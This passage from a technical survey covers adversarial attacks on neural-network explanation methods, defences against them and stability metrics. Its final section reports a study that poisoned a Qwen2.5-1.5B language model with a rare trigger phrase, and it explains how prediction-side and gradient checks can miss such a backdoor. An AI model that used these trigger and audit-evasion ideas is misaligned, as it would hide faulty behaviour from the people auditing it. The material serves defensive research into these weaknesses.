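Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network's layers. Their attack resembles PGD and takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases D. It can lower the scores of the most important pixels, move the map's centre of mass or shift importance to a chosen area.

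ReLU networks pose an obstacle, because their slopes are constant within each linear region. A gradient explanation therefore doesn't change under tiny steps, and the attack has nothing to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the attack on a copy of the network with each ReLU replaced by the softplus function,

softplus_β(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt)),

which rounds off the bend and comes closer to a ReLU as β grows. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

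They tested the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Even random changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel kept less than 30% of them in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Deliberate attacks of the same size kept far fewer. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. In one photograph, the attack moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

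The overlap figures overstate what a person would notice. A highlighted patch that shifts by a few pixels can lose most of its overlap, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise barely changed the overall shape of the maps. The distance the centre of mass moved matched visible changes better than overlap did.

They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it most. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the original five most influential training images remained in the top five after a one-step attack with ε = 8.

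Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal, which was to reproduce any chosen explanation while keeping the network's whole output nearly constant. They minimise

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, f the output and γ the weight on keeping the output fixed. In one example, they changed a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looked the same, but its explanation became that of a photograph of a cat. They attacked six attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other architectures and CIFAR-10 gave comparable results.

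### Why the explanation can change first

For a small perturbation δ, the margin g changes by about ∇g·δ and its gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of g's second derivatives. An input with d numbers has d − 1 independent directions in which ∇g·δ is zero. An attacker can move the input in these directions and barely affect the margin, while the gradient may change considerably. The prediction stays the same until the margin reaches zero, so a gradient explanation can change before the prediction does wherever the function curves.

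In the running example, the gradient changes from 1 to −5 at x = 0.5, but the class doesn't change until x = 0.8. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the explanation but lowers the margin only from 1.49 to 1.45. If a second input z adds directly to the margin, an attacker can change the explanation while keeping the margin constant. The margin is 1.49 at both (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0.04), but the gradient turns by 124 degrees, from (1, 1) to (−5, 1). These points are 0.045 apart, whereas changing the class from the first point requires a move of at least 0.30.

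Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby points p and p₀ on the surface of a softplus network,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀),

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that area, d is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. In a ReLU network, the surface has creases where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no limit. The path along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line, which allows two very similar images to have very different explanations.

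Because the bound shrinks with β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a softplus copy of the network with a small β and keeping the original network for predictions. They prove that for a one-layer network this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution. Their method takes one run of the network, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs. It recovered the original explanations from manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were much less successful.

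Applied to the hidden unit of the running example, the method gives these slopes:

| β | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.49 | Slope at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no smoothing) | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.61 | −3.39 |
| 10 | 0.96 | −1.85 | −2.15 |
| 1 | −1.27 | −1.985 | −2.015 |

At β = 10, the jump between 0.49 and 0.51 shrinks from 6 to 0.3, and the slope at 0 stays nearly correct. At β = 1, the jump almost disappears, but the slope at 0 has the wrong sign. Dombrowski and colleagues found that β values around 1 worked well for their image networks, but the right value depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network.

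Ghorbani and colleagues also blame the number of inputs. They analyse a score of the form S = q(w·x), where q is a curved function, and show that the perturbation ε sign(w) changes each feature's importance by a relative amount of

ε‖w‖₁ q″(w·x) / q′(w·x),

which grows with the number of inputs because ‖w‖₁ does. However, this amount is the same for every feature. They scale each map so that its scores add up to 1, which cancels such a change completely. The simple model therefore cannot account for their results, which require a network in which the gradient changes direction as well as length. In their tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changed the explanation most was largely at right angles to the one that changed the prediction most.

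### Fragile explanation or changed behaviour?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of gradient maps to the network, although others often take these attacks as evidence that explanation methods are unreliable. A gradient map correctly measures the network's slopes at one input, both before and after the attack, so if the maps differ, the slopes differ. The researchers still consider the fragility a practical problem, because a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose different places for two scans that look identical.

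The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is supposed to cover. The gradient in the running example correctly gives the slope at 0.49, but it fails as a description of the surrounding region almost immediately to the right of that point.

A simple argument links the two. Suppose that the linear explanations made at two nearby inputs both stay within an error t of the classifier over the same ball of radius ρ. They can then differ from each other by at most 2t anywhere in the ball. But two linear functions whose slopes differ by Δ must differ by at least ρ‖Δ‖ somewhere in it, so

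ρ ≤ 2t / ‖Δ‖.

With slopes of 1 and −5 and a tolerance of 0.25, ρ can be at most 0.083. Both explanations actually hold from 0.458 to 0.542, a half-width of 0.042. A successful attack on a gradient explanation thus shows that the explanations before and after it cannot both hold over a wide region, even if each is exact at its own input. It does not show which of them fails sooner or how close the decision boundary is.

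### Requiring a change when the prediction flips

If a faithful explanation must change when the model's behaviour does, a lack of change could expose an unfaithful one. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, built a test on this idea. They change a text until the classifier's prediction flips, then compare how an explainer ranks the words before and after. Adversarial sensitivity is the average of

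d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with different words. Identical rankings give 0, unrelated ones 0.5 and reversed ones 1. Manna and Sett treat a high score as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

They used three attacks, which replaced words with similar ones, introduced misspellings, or changed details such as names, places and numbers. None of the attacks used gradients, because that might have favoured or penalised explainers that use them. They kept an altered text only if the classifier gave its new answer a probability of at least 70%. The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The last column gives comprehensiveness, the deletion score described earlier, for comparison.

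| Explainer | Similar words | Misspellings | Names and numbers | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

The plain gradient came last on all three datasets, with both BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. Multiplying the gradient by the input put it among the best explainers on adversarial sensitivity, but that version did worse than the plain gradient on comprehensiveness here. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58 throughout, which is about the score two unrelated rankings would get.

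The running example shows that an explanation can be faithful without passing the test. Moving from x = 0 to −1.01 changes the class from A to B, but the slope is 1 at both points. A correct gradient explanation stays the same, so the test would reject it. If the attack goes right instead, to 0.81, the slope changes to −5 and the same method passes. Whether the model's local behaviour changes at a decision boundary depends on the model.

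Many of the scores are well above 0.5, so the rankings tended to reverse. In a two-class task, rankings can reverse without any change in the model. If an explainer reports how much each word supports the predicted class, a word that counted for "positive" counts against "negative" when the prediction flips. A linear classifier with fixed weights would then get scores close to 1. This would also explain why every explainer except the plain gradient scored lower on AG News, which has more than two classes. An explainer that reports only the size of each word's effect cannot produce this reversal, which may be why the plain gradient did so badly.

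The two classifiers of hateful tweets were only 52% and 54% accurate, so it is unclear what reasoning a faithful explanation of them would reveal. The scores for the attack on names and numbers are also less certain, because the attack rarely succeeded and they come from few texts.

### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and ask whether the explanation stays the same when the output does. They object that tests based on small perturbations do not separate the stability of the explanation method from the robustness of the network. For one image, adding random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. A different explanation would be unsurprising when the predicted class changes.

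They therefore count an input x̃ as similar to x only if it is close to x and the predicted class has nearly the same raw score:

‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ and |F_y(x̃) − F_y(x)| ≤ δ.

Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the attributions of x and those of inputs for which the classifier gives similar outputs. Lower values are better. Kiourti and colleagues produce these inputs by training a generative adversarial network for each image. One part of the network generates images, and another learns to distinguish them from copies of the original. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

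They compared a well-trained and a badly trained classifier on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both classifiers on every dataset, while an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, that measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained classifier and fourth for the badly trained one.

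A stable ranking is weak evidence that the measure is right, since a measure that did not depend on the model would also rank the methods the same way every time. Like max-sensitivity, OSR gives a perfect score to an explanation that is the same for every input. SmoothGrad had the second-best OSR but the lowest fidelity. Fidelity was measured as the correlation between the attributions of removed pixels and the resulting drop in the classifier's score.

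Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar behaviour. In the running example, the margins at x = 0 and x = 0.6 are equal but the slopes are different. If ρ is at least 0.6, OSR penalises the gradient for correctly differing between these points, as relative output stability does.

Kiourti and colleagues' definition requires a generated image's score to be close to the original's, but the published training loss they use to generate the images pushes the scores apart. It penalises a generated image unless its score is at least δ below the original's. They set δ to 5 and rely mainly on the requirement that the class stay the same, so their test may be more like the older tests than its definition suggests.

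### Do robust models have better explanations?

Because the network's curvature makes explanations change, training that reduces curvature should make them more stable. Adversarial training appears to do this. The study that introduced infidelity found that adversarial training improved both infidelity and max-sensitivity on MNIST. SmoothGrad had a far smaller effect, lowering the gradient's infidelity only from 2.42 to 1.88 on the ordinary network and from 0.36 to 0.35 on the adversarially trained one.

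Part of the improvement from adversarial training could come from smaller scores. Comparing each attribution with the best possible one for the same network removes the effect of scale, because dividing all the scores by a constant affects both equally.

| Attribution | Infidelity, ordinary | Multiple of optimum | Infidelity, robust | Multiple of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.42 | 5.3 | 0.36 | 6.0 |
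| Integrated Gradients | 1.78 | 3.9 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Least-squares optimum | 0.46 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |

The multiples barely changed. Adversarial training made the network easier to explain, its scores smaller, or both, but it did not bring the gradient closer to the best available attribution.

A robust network may also rely on the wrong features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that an attribution map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region. Their method, EGAT, combines adversarial training with penalties for maps that change under attack or differ from a reference map of important areas. The table compares EGAT with ordinary training on four of their eight image sets, using a ten-step PGD attack. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are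 better.

| Image set | Accuracy under attack | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% → 98.2% | 0.5 → 9.7 | 38.7 → 1.4 |
| SUN09 | 7.0% → 52.2% | 18.6 → 16.4 | 27.2 → 34.2 |
| Wildlife camera 46 | 3.6% → 42.4% | 43.4 → 58.4 | 15.0 → 52.1 |
| Wildlife camera 100 | 12.1% → 55.3% | 54.5 → 86.5 | 26.3 → 51.3 |

Accuracy under attack rose on all eight sets. Comprehensiveness improved on seven sets, but sufficiency got worse on seven. So on most sets, removing the highlighted area hurt the prediction more than before, but that area alone supported it less well. The reference map is also questionable, since Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image. They argue that it captures contrast and object outlines, but it also rewards the network for highlighting a bright background.

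### Stable gradients from a large learning rate

Adversarial training is slow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports that ordinary training can make gradient explanations about as stable as adversarial training does if the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is large enough. Earlier research had found that large updates steer training away from solutions where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss then also curves less sharply as the input changes.

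The assumptions are strong. Training must be stable and close to convergence, the loss must have second derivatives everywhere, which excludes ReLU networks, and a ratio involving the sizes of the layers' signals, weights and gradients must not fall as the learning rate rises. The main support is therefore experimental. The researchers trained networks on Imagenette and searched for the small perturbation that most changed the gradient's direction, penalizing changes to the output. Their score is 0 if the direction cannot change and can reach about 2 if it can reverse.

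| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | Sensitivity | Vision transformer: accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

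For ResNet-50, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and a score of 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Training with the large learning rate matched training with the gradient penalty, which took about four times as long.

The last row shows the danger of judging an explanation by its stability. Replacing the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with softplus units made its gradients perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues use the softplus copy only for explanations, so the original network's predictions would not change. But if the copy can no longer classify images, its gradients explain little about how the original network classifies them.

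The attack may also have missed some instability. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of raw scores because log-probabilities curve even within a linear region of a ReLU network. This gives the attack a slope to follow without a softplus copy of the network. But that slope does not reflect the bends between regions, where the gradient can change direction abruptly. With only two classes, the gradient's direction is constant within each region, so the attack would have no slope to follow. Gradient masking causes the same problem in attacks on predictions.

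The benefit often does not extend to explanations based on attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The softmax function makes these weights add up to 1, so they cannot change much if they must stay close to equal. If they can concentrate on one part, an attacker may be able to move them to another. With two parts, for example, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes the weight vector by 1.13 in the l2 norm.

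Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in an attention map grows as the attention weights can concentrate more. A large learning rate allows more concentration, so it can make attention maps less stable while making gradients more stable. Replacing softmax with a version whose weights need not add up to 1 restored the stability benefit for attention maps, but only with some activation functions, and this change rules out using existing pretrained weights. All these experiments trained networks from scratch on small datasets.

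### Stability scores for security classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured robustness and explanation stability together for classifiers that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. They mainly tested random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Their Robustness Index is the average accuracy under attack for perturbations from zero to a maximum size. Their Explainability Stability Index, or ESI, uses D(ε), the average change in the SHAP values at perturbation size ε:

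ESI = 1 − average over ε of D(ε)/D(ε_max).

| Dataset | Model | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| Phishing pages | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 intrusions | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 intrusions | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| Encrypted traffic | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
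| Encrypted traffic | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes from small differences in the output, almost always fails against XGBoost. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so the estimated slopes are usually zero. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, gives a better measure of the model's vulnerability. Even the failed ZOO attacks changed XGBoost's SHAP values, which supports the claim that explanations can change while predictions stay the same.

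The ESI values support less than they seem to because the index divides each change by the largest one. It therefore depends on how early the change happens as ε increases, not on how large it is. If the SHAP values change in proportion to ε, the ESI is 0.5 whether the change is small or large. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this and advise against using the index to compare the size of changes between models.

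Their grid of perturbation sizes also sets a minimum ESI. With ten evenly spaced sizes and the trapezoidal rule, which they use for the Robustness Index, an explanation that changes fully at the first non-zero size gets an ESI of 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost has exactly this value on encrypted traffic, so its SHAP values changed about as much at the smallest perturbation as at the largest, as one might expect when an input crosses nearby thresholds. The ESI doesn't show whether an analyst would notice the change. On a fourth dataset, the difference between the two models was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

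Adversarial training raised the Robustness Index of a small neural network by 0.08 to 0.12. Training XGBoost on examples from Square Attack raised its index on phishing pages from 0.37 to 0.76. Rajhans and Khawarev compared accuracy and robustness before and after adversarial training, but not ESI, so their results don't show whether the explanations also became more stable.

### Models that no test of predictions can separate

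An explanation might also reveal a fault that tests of a model's predictions miss. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) define a prediction-side certificate as any quantity that can be calculated from the inputs, labels and predictions in the certification data, such as accuracy, calibration or coverage (how often a set of predicted labels includes the correct one). They prove that two models can agree on every such certificate while their "explanation fidelity" differs by any chosen amount below 1 and one of them becomes much less accurate when the data change.

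The proof adds an input v that is always zero in the certification data. A reliable model gives v zero weight, and a compromised model gives it a large weight W. Their predictions agree on all the certification data because Wv is zero, but their explanations differ because the gradient with respect to v is 0 for the reliable model and W for the compromised one. The compromised model starts to make mistakes when inputs with v = 1 appear. In a numerical version, fidelity fell from 1 to below 0.19, and accuracy on the changed data was 0.82 for one model and 0.41 for the other. A second theorem extends the argument to inputs that vary only slightly in the certification data.

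The proof is sound, but it uses "fidelity" in an unusual sense, to mean how closely a model's pattern of sensitivities matches that of a reference model. The gradient describes the compromised model perfectly, including its weight on v, so the explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It scores badly because the model's sensitivities differ from those of the reference model.

The same issue affects an experiment on 30,066 Telegram messages, in which a linear classifier predicted which messages would be widely forwarded. Cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 increased the attributions' distance from the reference pattern from 0.13 to 0.33, while coverage stayed at 0.91. Shakhovska and colleagues describe this as a failure of explanation stability that coverage does not measure. But the attributions added up to each model's output almost exactly, so they correctly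 described a classifier that had learned different weights from less data.

The restriction to certification data matters even more. Take two models with the margins

g₁ = x and g₂ = x − 10v.

At x = 1 and v = 0, both models have a margin of 1. The minimum adversarial distortion in the l2 norm is 1 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, so a measure of local sensitivity distinguishes them. Shakhovska and colleagues list certified adversarial robustness among the prediction-side guarantees, but the theorem does not cover it, because such a guarantee concerns all the points around an input, including those where v is not zero.

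They also conclude that nobody with access only through a vendor's interface can certify a model against this kind of failure before deployment. But users of such an interface can normally choose their own inputs, and a single query at x = 1 and v = 0.2 exposes the problem by giving g₂ a margin of −1. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise found that auditing becomes much easier when the auditor can choose the inputs.

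Choosing the right query is harder when the fault depends on a rare combination of features. In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data that linked a rare phrase to an answer chosen by the attacker. Coverage on ordinary messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 however many training examples contained the phrase. When they added the phrase to new messages, the model gave the attacker's answer to 99% of them, compared with 39% for a clean model. Tests on ordinary data can therefore miss a planted trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase might never try it.

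Gradients can miss a trigger as well. Change the compromised model's margin to

g₃ = x − 10 max(0, v − 0.1).

When v is zero, g₃ has the same value and gradient as g₁. It would therefore pass a certificate based on gradients at the certification data, just as it passes the prediction-side certificates. But at x = 1, raising v by slightly more than 0.2 changes the predicted class. Checking the margin over the whole region around the input would reveal this.
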